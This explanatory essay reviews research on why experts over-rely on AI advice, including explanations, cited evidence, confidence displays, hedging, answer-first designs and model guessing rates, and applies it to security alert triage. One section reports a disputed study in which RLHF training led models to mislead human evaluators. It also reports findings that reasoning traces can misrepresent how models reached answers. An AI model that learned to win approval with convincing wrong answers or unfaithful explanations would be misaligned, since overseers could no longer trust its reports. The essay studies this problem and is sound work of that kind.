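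In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?* (2026), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos found that labelling advice as coming from an AI rather than a colleague made experts defer to it more. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10, which they attributed to either a colleague or an AI. A list marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect. Some teachers saw four correct answers and others saw only one, so a fair grade was 8 or 2, and the proposed grade was too harsh or too generous respectively.

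When the proposed grade was too harsh, the teachers' own grades ended up 1.59 points from the fair grade if the proposal was labelled as an AI's, and 1.39 points away if it was labelled as a colleague's. The paper's headline figure, a 22% greater distance from the fair grade under the AI label, is statistically adjusted. The raw averages differ by about 14%. When the proposed grade was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

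The extra deference was strongest among teachers who were younger, more highly educated or more confident with technology, though the estimates for some of these groups overlap. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of it to a belief that the AI was competent, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the AI as less able than the human grader in both situations. The teachers may have thought a machine would get strictness right, but the experiment did not test this directly.

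A fixed instruction to trust AI more, or less, would therefore help one group and harm the other. The Danish physicians compared an unfamiliar tool with a familiar one, while the teachers compared a machine with a colleague. Either difference could explain why the results diverge.

### Code can be run and logs can be queried

The drop in the Pakistani trial may overstate what would happen in technical work, at least where a check takes seconds and gives a clear answer. A physician reading a written case can't order another blood test, but a developer can run the code that a model has explained, and a security analyst can search the logs for the login that a model has called routine. Such checks also protect against under-reliance. A developer who doubts a correct fix can test it, whereas the physicians in Goh's study had to decide how far to believe GPT-4 from its text and whatever they could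 look up.

The Greek teachers' results are a reason not to expect too much from easy checks. The teachers only had to count the answers marked correct, yet whichever label the grade carried, they corrected only about half of a three-point error in the harsh grade. Some may have believed the student's work deserved less than 8 for other reasons, and a charitable donation of 50 cents per survey gave them little incentive to be careful. Still, a check helps only the people who carry it out. The proof tool for Eiffel returned a verdict on every attempt, so the programmers who used it almost never submitted a wrong fix from the model unaltered.

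The experiments with false labels apply more directly to security work, because analysts also decide which cases to investigate. Suppose a model labels 200 alerts high risk and 200 low risk, but each group contains ten attacks, so the labels are worthless. Analysts who trust the labels investigate 90% of the high-risk group and 30% of the low-risk group.

| Model's label | Alerts | Investigated | Attacks found | Attacks per alert investigated |
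|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 200 | 180 | 9 | 5% |
| Low risk | 200 | 60 | 3 | 5% |

Finding three times as many attacks among the high-risk alerts could easily mislead the team into thinking the model sorts alerts well. Seven attacks remain in the low-risk group, compared with one in the high-risk group. The last column reveals this mistake only if the analysts picked the 60 low-risk alerts at random. If they picked the ones that looked most suspicious, the low-risk group would seem more dangerous than it is, and they might reject a model that sorts alerts well. A physician would face ethical objections to withholding a promising drug from randomly chosen patients, but a security team can investigate a random sample of low-risk alerts using only its analysts' time.

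## Whether explanations help experts notice errors

A security analyst who receives a verdict without an explanation can accept it, reject it or redo the work. An explanation from the language model may expose a mistake. For example, the model might label a Tuesday login harmless because the weekly backup was due. An analyst who knows that the backup runs on Sundays can reject that verdict without opening a log.

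The same reasons could make the mistake harder to catch, because an analyst who doesn't know the backup schedule may assume the agent investigated the alert properly. In the phishing trial, analysts always saw the agent's verdict and explanation together, so Bono could not tell which of the two led them to dismiss attacks as harmless. To separate the two effects, researchers have to show people the same answers with different explanations, or with none.

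### People who could not check the answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how well people judge a model's answers to hard questions from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. They recruited high-school graduates, who knew enough maths, physics and chemistry to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each participant saw eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each was correct. Participants earned $3, plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

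The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the model's answer. The other four also saw either the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates while working towards an answer), a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it. A different model wrote the arguments afterwards.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
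|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

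The one-sided argument for the model's answer raised the over-reliance rate from 54.2% to 58.0% but lowered false trust, because it raised acceptance of right answers even more. False trust also depends on how often the model is wrong. If one answer in 20 had been wrong instead of half, and people had still accepted right and wrong answers at the rates seen in the study, false trust among those who saw this argument would have been about 4%.

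The one-sided argument was the only explanation that made people accept more wrong answers. The full reasoning trace left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged and raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points. The abstract is therefore only half right when it reports that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments made people accept more answers "regardless of their correctness". People who saw the full trace judged 60.4% of answers correctly, as did people who saw arguments for and against, compared with 53.8% for people who saw the answer alone. Yet the abstract credits only the arguments for and against with helping people tell right answers from wrong ones.

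Arguments for and against an answer seem best when accepting a wrong answer would have serious consequences, since they produced the lowest over-reliance. But each condition had only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so differences of four or even seven points could easily be due to chance.

Experts can often check answers that these participants could not. When participants said they already knew the answer to a problem, those who saw no explanation judged 80% of the model's answers correctly, compared with 61.5% for those who saw arguments for and against the answer. These subgroups were very small, but a plausible argument could make someone doubt a correct answer they would otherwise have accepted.

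### Physicians given different explanations

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Each case included a short description and at least one scan. The radiologists worked alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards a single diagnosis.

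In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw a language model's step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate. Their accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher than that of radiologists working alone and 7.2 points higher than that of radiologists who saw only the model's diagnosis. They followed wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time, compared with between 25.0% and 30.6% for radiologists who saw only the diagnosis. These error rates don't support the study's conclusion that the reasoning helped physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

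Part of the gain came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its diagnoses, much as language models reviewing code changed their verdicts when asked to explain and fix a fault. GPT-4 was right on 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not. On cases where its correctness did not differ between formats, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. But that comparison leaves out some of the cases where the advice mattered most, and step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for the model's correctness.

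When the model was wrong, radiologists did worst with the list of five diagnoses, following an incorrect first choice between 63% and 80% of the time. In the published example, most of the text explains why the other four diagnoses are less likely, so it makes a case for the first rather than giving arguments for and against it. The comparison between formats is loose because the model was wrong on different cases in each, seven with the list and four with the step-by-step reasoning.

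Researchers from MIT, Columbia and elsewhere asked whether an AI's explanations affect experts and the public differently. In Xu, Hu and colleagues' *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), 623 members of the public judged whether photographs showed melanoma, a skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was right on ten of the 12 images each person saw.

| Effect on the public's accuracy | AI right | AI wrong |
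|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With a language model's explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The explanation therefore added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. If all errors are equally serious, it helped the public on balance as long as the AI was wrong less than about 42% of the time.

4.8 ÷ (4.8 + 6.5) ≈ 42%

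Missing a melanoma is far worse than worrying about a mole, so the real threshold depends on which kind of error the explanation adds.

The same researchers asked 153 primary care physicians to name skin conditions from photographs. Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever the explanation. Overall, accuracy improved least with the language model's explanations and most with the prediction alone, though that difference was not statistically significant. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (2026), an MIT news article, the study's lead author, Orson Xu, suggests this is because clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, whereas non-experts use the explanation to form an opinion.

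That account is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Working alone, the physicians named the right condition first in only 11.5% of cases, so wrong advice could not have lowered their accuracy much even if they had always followed it. Medical students given the same task appeared more deferential, but the researchers counted people as deferential if they were never right when the AI was wrong. That would include a student who ignored the AI and didn't know the answer.

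### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Many earlier experiments found that explanations improve people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in those experiments was usually much more accurate than the people. Explanations could therefore have raised people's accuracy just by making them agree with the AI more often, without helping them spot its errors. The same problem affects the radiology trial, where GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists.

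Bansal and colleagues removed this advantage by choosing questions on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. Crowd workers decided whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who had AI help saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted text in the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions.

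The explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. They generally made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI was wrong, the explanations lowered accuracy on the beer reviews and the logic questions but raised it by 5% on the book reviews. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily see the AI's mistakes on the book reviews and so learned to rely on it less.

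In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue that explanations often fail to reduce overreliance because they don't make the AI's answer easier to check. For example, if an AI explains its answer by highlighting a phrase in a beer review, someone who wants to check the answer still has to read the review. They tested this by asking crowd workers which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from an AI that was wrong about a fifth of the time.

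Some workers saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, and the route passed through a wall when the AI was wrong. Seeing the route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were slow to solve by hand, but not in the small or medium ones. Written directions such as "left, up, right" worked no better than no explanation, because they were also tedious to follow. In a version where the route turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 workers accepted a wrong answer. Workers also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

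These results fit a simple comparison of costs. If a check reliably catches errors, it is worth making when

cost of checking < chance that the model is wrong × cost of accepting a wrong answer

The person could also ignore the model and do the task herself. An explanation reduces over-reliance when it makes checking the answer easier than solving the task, and easy enough to be worth doing given the expected loss from accepting the answer unchecked. A small maze is already easy to solve, so the drawn route changes little. Most participants could neither solve the exam questions nor properly check the explanations, so they had to go by how convincing the explanations were.

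Mazes are a favourable test of whether explanations help people notice errors, because anyone can see that a route through a wall is wrong. Explanations of a scan or a log are rarely so easy to judge.

### Three explanations of one log entry

Consider again the backup account's login at three in the morning. Suppose the log contains these lines:

```
4107  02:58:10  scheduler  started weekly backup, job 8831
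4112  03:00:02  login      account "backup" from 203.0.113.40
4113  03:00:05  transfer   account "backup", 6.2 GB, job 8831
```

The model could report the same verdict in three ways, and each leaves the analyst a different amount of work.

| Model's answer | What she must do to check it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| "Harmless." | Investigate from the beginning | 15 minutes |
| "Harmless. This was the weekly backup, and the address belongs to the backup provider." | Find the schedule, the job record and the owner of the address | 12 minutes |
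| "Harmless. Line 4107 starts backup job 8831, and line 4113 records the transfer under that job." | Read two lines | 1 minute |

Suppose the model is wrong about one such entry in 50, and the analyst acts as though missing a theft were as bad as losing five hours. Her expected loss from accepting the verdict is then six minutes.

300 minutes ÷ 50 = 6 minutes

She will check the answer that cites log lines and accept the other two unchecked. The fluent story shortens checking by only three minutes, too little to change her decision. Her employer might want all three answers checked. If the firm would lose 100 hours to a theft, the expected loss is two hours, which makes all three checks worthwhile. The firm could give her time for the longer checks or require the model to cite its evidence.

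An explanation can make checking easier and still lead to less of it, if it persuades the analyst that the model is less likely to be wrong. If her estimate of the error rate falls from one in 50 to one in 500, the expected loss falls to 36 seconds, and she will skip even the one-minute check. The maze experiments don't show this effect, since written directions did not raise over-reliance in them, but it could explain why Bansal's workers accepted more wrong answers when they saw an explanation.

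### Citations that seem to support the answer

A cited line also has to show whether the model's conclusion is correct. Suppose a thief logs in with the backup account while the real backup is running, and line 4113 shows the transfer without a job number. The model might cite lines 4107 and 4112 instead. The analyst reads them and confirms that a backup had started and the backup account had logged in. Both lines are genuine and relevant, but neither shows that the transfer was part of the backup.

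Forty-six doctors working in dermatology had a similar difficulty in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). They answered multiple-choice questions alone, then saw a model's answer with the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. They rated whether each passage supported the model's answer and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

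In 48 cases, the physician was initially right and the model was wrong. Physicians switched to a wrong answer in 17 of these cases (35%). Almost all of the switches happened when a citation seemed to support the model's answer.

| Physician's view of the citations | Kept own right answer when the model was wrong | Switched to the model's right answer when wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| At least one seemed supportive | 8 of 23 (35%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
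| None seemed supportive | 23 of 25 (92%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |

Physicians had to rate every passage before they could continue, so these mistakes were probably not all due to skipped checks. Chanda and colleagues think physicians failed to distinguish passages on the right topic from passages that established the answer.

But the researchers did not randomly assign supportive and unsupportive citations. The physicians gave their ratings after seeing the model's answer, and those it had already convinced may have judged its sources generously. An experiment that attached good, merely relevant and contradictory passages to the same wrong answer could distinguish between the two explanations. Until then, an analyst who opens a cited log line should ask whether it would look different if the verdict were wrong, because some lines, such as 4107 and 4112, would look the same.

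### Does training make wrong answers more convincing?

Companies commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train language models to produce more of what people rate highly. Raters can reward only what looks right to them, so a model might learn to be convincing as well as correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with two small models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave 35 freelancers three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, and gave ten students ten minutes to judge each program.

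After training, the models were hardly more accurate, but people approved their mistakes more often. The students approved 47.9% of wrong programs, up from 29.6%, and the approval rate for wrong answers about the passages rose by about 24 points. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so the increase was not due to less effort. The programs were harder to read, so the students depended more on those tests, and faulty programs often passed them.

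Wen and colleagues found in a pilot that people check programs with a few simple tests, so they rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests available rather than training it directly on human ratings. Training this way does little to make the model handle harder cases correctly.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs may account for much of the original result. In the passage task, for example, the program that scored the answers was not given the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but not for being true. They corrected the problems in one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. In a post on the forum LessWrong, they add that they do not question the general idea that training on human feedback gives models an incentive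 to mislead people.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) is also consistent with that general idea. It reports that training on human feedback raised satisfaction ratings but also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that are literally true but misleading. But more misleading language doesn't necessarily lead people to accept more wrong answers. The figures from Wen and colleagues are therefore best read as results from an early, disputed test, not as an estimate of how convincing current models' mistakes are.

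### Explanations that report the model's reasoning

An explanation can make people feel they understand how a model reached its answer even when it doesn't describe that process. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI arrived at its answer. Participants said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written afterwards, but only 56.5% of the reasoning traces, which DeepSeek R1 had generated before answering.

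Even a trace may not show what the model did. Palod and colleagues cite earlier research in which traces did not faithfully reflect how models reached their answers and could be wrong when the answer was right. They also point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users a summary of the trace.

An analyst can judge a single log entry without knowing how the model reached its verdict. If the model cites a log line that ties a transfer to the scheduled backup, she has good evidence that the transfer is harmless, even if the model guessed. But she needs to know the model's actual reasoning to decide which of its future verdicts to trust. A model that clears every login from an account called "backup" could be right for months, citing real log lines each time, and then clear a thief who logs in with that account.

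## Showing how uncertain the model is

An uncertainty display is meant to help an analyst decide whether to check a model's verdict. She can't reinvestigate every alert the model clears, so a reliable hint about which verdicts are more likely to be wrong might help her more than an explanation that gives her reasons to check.

The simplest way to show uncertainty about the backup account's login at three in the morning is a general accuracy figure, such as "95% of this tool's harmless verdicts are correct". Bono gave the phishing analysts figures of this kind, which are the same for every alert with the same verdict. A tool could instead attach a score to this particular verdict, such as "82% likely to be harmless", or a colour that stands for a range of scores. It could also hedge in words, such as "This is probably the weekly backup, but I'm not certain", or highlight the doubtful part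 of its answer, perhaps the claim that the address belongs to the backup provider.

### What calibration does and does not promise

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is correct. If a tool marks 100 alerts as "90% likely to be harmless" and 90 of them are harmless, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 70 are harmless, it is overconfident.

A perfectly calibrated score can still be useless for choosing what to check. Suppose an agent clears 1,000 alerts, of which 20 are attacks, and the analyst has time to re-examine 200.

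| Display | Scores shown | Attacks among those alerts | Attacks in the 200 she re-examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% on all 1,000 | 20 | about 4 |
| B | 99.75% on 800 | 2 | none |
| | 91% on the other 200 | 18 | 18 |

Both displays are perfectly accurate about how often the agent is right. With display A she has to choose alerts at random, while display B leads her to nearly all the attacks. Like display A, a general accuracy figure can correct her overall opinion of the tool but can't show her which verdicts are wrong.

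Calibration also depends on the mix of alerts. If a new campaign triples the number of attacks that the agent mistakes for routine traffic, the scores will be too high until someone recalculates them, and nothing on the screen will look different.

### From a score to a decision

A score of 91% sounds reassuring, but whether it is high enough depends on what the errors cost. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use a standard rule for this. An analyst should investigate when

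chance of an attack ≥ cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

If a needless investigation takes 15 minutes and a missed theft is as bad as losing five hours, an alert is worth investigating when its chance of being an attack is above 15 ÷ 315, or about 4.8%. So she should investigate all 200 alerts marked "91% likely to be harmless", since each has a 9% chance of being an attack. Few people will do this arithmetic forty times a shift, and Chowdhury and Tanvir propose showing, beside the calibrated score, a recommendation that weighs the time an investigation takes against the harm of a missed theft.

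The researchers tested the idea in a simulation, using fixed rules in place of human analysts. They treated each record in a public collection of network traffic as an alert and scored the alerts with two conventional classifiers rather than a language model. The simulated analyst escalated an alert when the chance of an attack was at least 50% if the display showed only a verdict, and at least 70% if it showed a raw, uncalibrated score. With the proposed display, the threshold was 9.1%, because the researchers assumed that a missed attack was ten times as bad as a false alarm.

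Chowdhury and Tanvir report that the raw score significantly increased missed attacks and that their own display cut the cost of errors "by orders of magnitude". The first result follows from the rules, because someone who waits for 70% will miss every attack that someone who waits for 50% misses, and possibly more. The paper proposes an experiment to test whether real analysts become stricter when they see a raw score, but does not run it. Much of the second result probably comes from the lower threshold, which a company could apply without displaying any score. The design's safety rule escalates alerts with a calibrated score near 50%, but at these costs it never changes a decision, because those scores are already far above 9.1%.

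### A colour for each diagnosis

Qazi and colleagues designed a trial that tests an uncertainty display on physicians, as a follow-up to their study of 44 physicians who received planted errors. The trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, uses six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, according to the copy of its registration on Syfrah. One group of physicians sees the recommendations alone. The other also gets a two-part cue, which the researchers call a behavioural nudge. The first part, "baseline accuracy anchoring", is a general accuracy figure that gives physicians a starting point for how far to trust the model. The second is a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. The registration requires every participant to have had at least ten hours of training in using a language model.

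The two parts could affect reliance differently. People often underestimate an aid, as Skitka's students did, so an accurate figure for the model's accuracy may make some physicians rely on it more, whether its advice is right or wrong. The colours are meant to make physicians trust the model more in some cases and less in others. Because each physician gets both parts or neither, the trial can't show which part caused any effect.

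Much also depends on how the colours are assigned. If wrong recommendations reliably carry a warning colour, the trial measures whether physicians heed a good warning. If the colour reflects the model's own confidence, a confident mistake gets a reassuring colour, which gives the physician one more reason to accept it.

The registration lists the trial as still recruiting, with a target of 50 physicians, and reports no results. The trial mainly tests whether the cue makes physicians less likely to accept incorrect recommendations uncritically. A warning can also make physicians reject good advice, so a hospital would need to know about both effects. Suppose, for illustration, that the cue had the following effects.

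| | Accepted without the cue | Accepted with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | 60% | 40% |
| Right advice | 95% | 90% |

Here, each acceptance of wrong advice and each rejection of right advice counts as one error. If half the recommendations are wrong, as they were for one group in the earlier trial, the cue removes ten errors per 100 cases and adds 2.5. If only one recommendation in 20 is wrong, it removes one error per 100 cases and adds almost five. With these numbers, the cue adds as many errors as it removes when the model is wrong in a fifth of cases.

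20 × share wrong = 5 × share right, so share wrong = 20%

An uncertainty cue could therefore help in a trial with many planted errors but do harm in a clinic where the model is usually right. As models improve, the cue's effect on how experts respond to correct advice matters more.

### "I'm not sure, maybe it's"

Most chatbot users see no confidence scores or colour coding, so they can judge the model's uncertainty only from its wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers introduced by different phrases.

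| Phrase before the answer | Relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I know it's" | 100% |

People almost never relied on answers hedged with "maybe". They treated "not 100% sure" the same as "I'm not sure", although someone who is not 100% sure could still be 95% sure. If a model accurately used that phrase for an answer with a 95% chance of being right, nearly everyone would discard a good answer. The results for phrases in the middle of the scale are hard to interpret. People relied on "I'm pretty sure" less often than "I believe", but the 12-point gap could be chance, because the published rates are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase.

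In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) tested whether hedging improves decisions as well as reducing reliance. They gave 404 people medical questions along with answers from a fictional AI search engine. First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" made participants agree with the answers less often and raised their accuracy. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Participants who saw hedges still accepted some wrong answers.

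Readers' confidence in an answer also depends on features that aren't meant to convey confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better at judging which answers were right.

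Both groups of researchers tested members of the public, who had little besides the wording to judge by. A specialist can check an answer against her own knowledge and may be less swayed by its length. But an analyst who reads three detailed paragraphs saying a login is legitimate could still feel surer than one who reads a single sentence, even if both answers rest on the same guess.

### Highlighting doubtful code

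A display can highlight the parts of a program that may be wrong. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tested two ways of choosing what to highlight. They gave 30 employees of a large technology company three short Python tasks, each with faulty code that Codex had written. Each programmer did one task without highlights and one with each kind of highlight.

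The first kind of highlight marked the tokens (words, symbols or parts of words) to which the model had assigned the lowest probability as it wrote. The second marked the tokens that programmers were most likely to change. To predict those changes, the researchers had nine other people repair the code beforehand, six per task, and marked whatever at least four of the six had edited. The two kinds covered almost the same amount of text.

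A low probability often means only that the model had several good ways to continue. A new variable might have a dozen sensible names, so any name the model picks will have a low probability without being a mistake. In one task, the program had to write a number in base 7, and the model's version added a stray "0" to every result. Highlighting low-probability text marked correct words such as "class", "if" and "return". Highlighting text that was likely to be edited marked only the "0".

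| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent, with a limit of ten (mean) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Tests passed (mean) | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters of new code (mean) | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Highlighted tokens that people changed | none shown | 26% | 65% |
| Usefulness of the highlights, from 1 to 7 (mean) | none shown | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Programmers were significantly faster with likely edits highlighted than with the model's low-probability tokens highlighted, but the speed advantage over no highlighting was only marginally significant. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. Highlighting low-probability tokens was no better than no highlighting on any measure, which the programmers' general preference for highlighting would not have revealed.

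The better highlights had an unfair advantage because they drew on repairs other people had already made to the same code. A working assistant would have to predict the edits to new code. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that it could learn this from large records of how programmers edit suggested code. Until someone builds and tests such a tool, the experiment shows only that good highlights help and that Codex's token probabilities were a poor basis for choosing what to highlight.

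Even these highlights missed a bug. Deleting the stray "0" made the base 7 program pass every test the participants had, but the program still failed in one case the tests did not cover. A programmer who assumed the rest of the code was correct because nothing else was highlighted would have made an omission error, much like the reviewers who started from ChatGPT's list of comments.

### How often current models guess

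These displays all need a model, or some other system, that can detect doubtful answers. One rough test is whether a model declines to answer when it would otherwise get the answer wrong. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual recall called AA-Omniscience, which has 3,000 questions according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm takes the questions a model didn't answer correctly and measures the share it answered wrongly instead of declining. It calls this the hallucination rate, though "guessing rate" describes it better.

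The October figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November figures from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model | Reported | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | 55% |
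| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 59% |

A model's guessing rate greatly affects how far a user can trust its answers. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly. Out of 100 questions, it would guess wrongly on about five and decline about 37, so roughly 93% of the answers it gave would be right. If a model knew just as much but guessed at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate, it would give about 25 wrong answers. Only 70% of its answers would then be right, and the wrong ones might be worded no differently from the right ones.

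More capable models don't necessarily guess less. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's overall index, but its guessing rate was nine points higher. Gemini 4 Carbon answered more questions correctly than Argon but also guessed more often when it lacked the answer. A security team that upgrades its model can't assume that the new one will be as likely as the old one to say when it doesn't have an answer. These rates aren't comparable with those published before October, when the firm revised the test by removing questions that had become too easy and correcting ambiguous ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

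The test covers recall of facts, so whether a model invents answers about obscure people or declines to answer may not show how well it reads a log. The model also either answers or declines, so the guessing rate doesn't show whether alerts marked "82% likely to be harmless" are harmless 82% of the time. A security centre that already has analysts recheck a random sample of alerts blind can find this out by sampling at each score.

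### When users stop saying "I don't know"

An AI's answer can make a user's own doubts disappear. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, reports five experiments with 3,132 people recruited online. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could also see an AI's answer, and the researchers had chosen questions that this AI almost always got wrong.

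In the last three experiments, some participants earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. Declining to answer cost nothing. The table shows the share of questions that participants declined to answer.

| Experiment | No AI, no reward | AI, no reward | No AI, reward | AI, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | not tested | not tested |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | not tested | not tested |
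| 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Participants in the first four experiments had to ask for the AI's answer, whereas in the last it appeared automatically. That made little difference.

In Experiment 2, people also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without AI or a reward, their average confidence was 30 and they were right 28% of the time, so they were very well calibrated on average. With AI, their average confidence was 76 and they were right 10% of the time.

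The reward made people with AI more willing to decline in experiments 3 and 4, but not in experiment 2. In experiment 2, the researchers explained the payments once at the start, while in the later two they repeated the explanation with every question. The repetition may have mattered, though by then they had also stopped asking about confidence. In all three experiments, the reward raised the share of right answers among people with AI by five to seven percentage points, even though the advice was the same. Where people could choose whether to see the advice, they also asked for it less often.

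The restoration was only partial, and people were still far from the behaviour that would have paid them best. Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. Based on the averages from experiment 3, participants with AI would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, and those without it about three cents.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people's reluctance to decline can't be explained as sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know it was usually wrong. Chatbots answer many film questions correctly, and the newer models the researchers tried often got all but the hardest question right. Someone used to such chatbots could reasonably have expected the AI's answer to be better than "I don't know", particularly when a wrong answer carried no penalty.

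Relying on AI is harder to defend when people could have answered correctly themselves. Across the experiments, participants with neither AI nor a reward were right 27.5% of the time, compared with 9.2% for those with AI. Some people with AI must have dropped, or never looked for, an answer they would have got right alone. Accuracy also improved with a reward, which supports this explanation because the money gave people no new information about films.

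These participants were not experts, and the questions were trivia. The experiments also don't show what happens when the AI is usually right, as it ordinarily is in a security centre or a clinic. The nearest equivalent in security work is leaving a ticket marked "uncertain", which the analysts in Banstola and colleagues' study never did when the agent's draft called the alert benign. Some may have had doubts they would have recorded if the agent had not already given an answer.

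## Asking for a judgement before the advice is seen

A model's answer can displace doubts that a person has not yet put into words. An analyst can protect hers by writing down her own judgement before she reads the model's. For the backup account's login, she might write "suspicious, because I don't think a backup was due tonight". If the model then labels it the weekly backup, she can see the conflict and knows to check the backup schedule. If she had read the model's answer first, she might never have thought about the schedule.

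Her employer can also use the record to count how often the model's advice corrects or overturns a first answer.

Answering first is one form of cognitive forcing. Doctors use others, such as checklists and a compulsory pause before a diagnosis.

### Clicking, waiting or answering first

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared three kinds of cognitive forcing in an online experiment with 199 members of the public. Each question showed a meal, and participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to replace and briefly explained its choice of substitutes. It picked the wrong ingredient to replace on a quarter of the questions.

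Some participants worked without AI. Others saw the AI's advice immediately, in some cases with a warning when its confidence was low. In the forcing designs, participants had to click a button to see the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first and then decide whether to change it.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
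| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | no advice | 64% | 48% |
| Would use the system often, from 1 to 5 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Found the system complex, from 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

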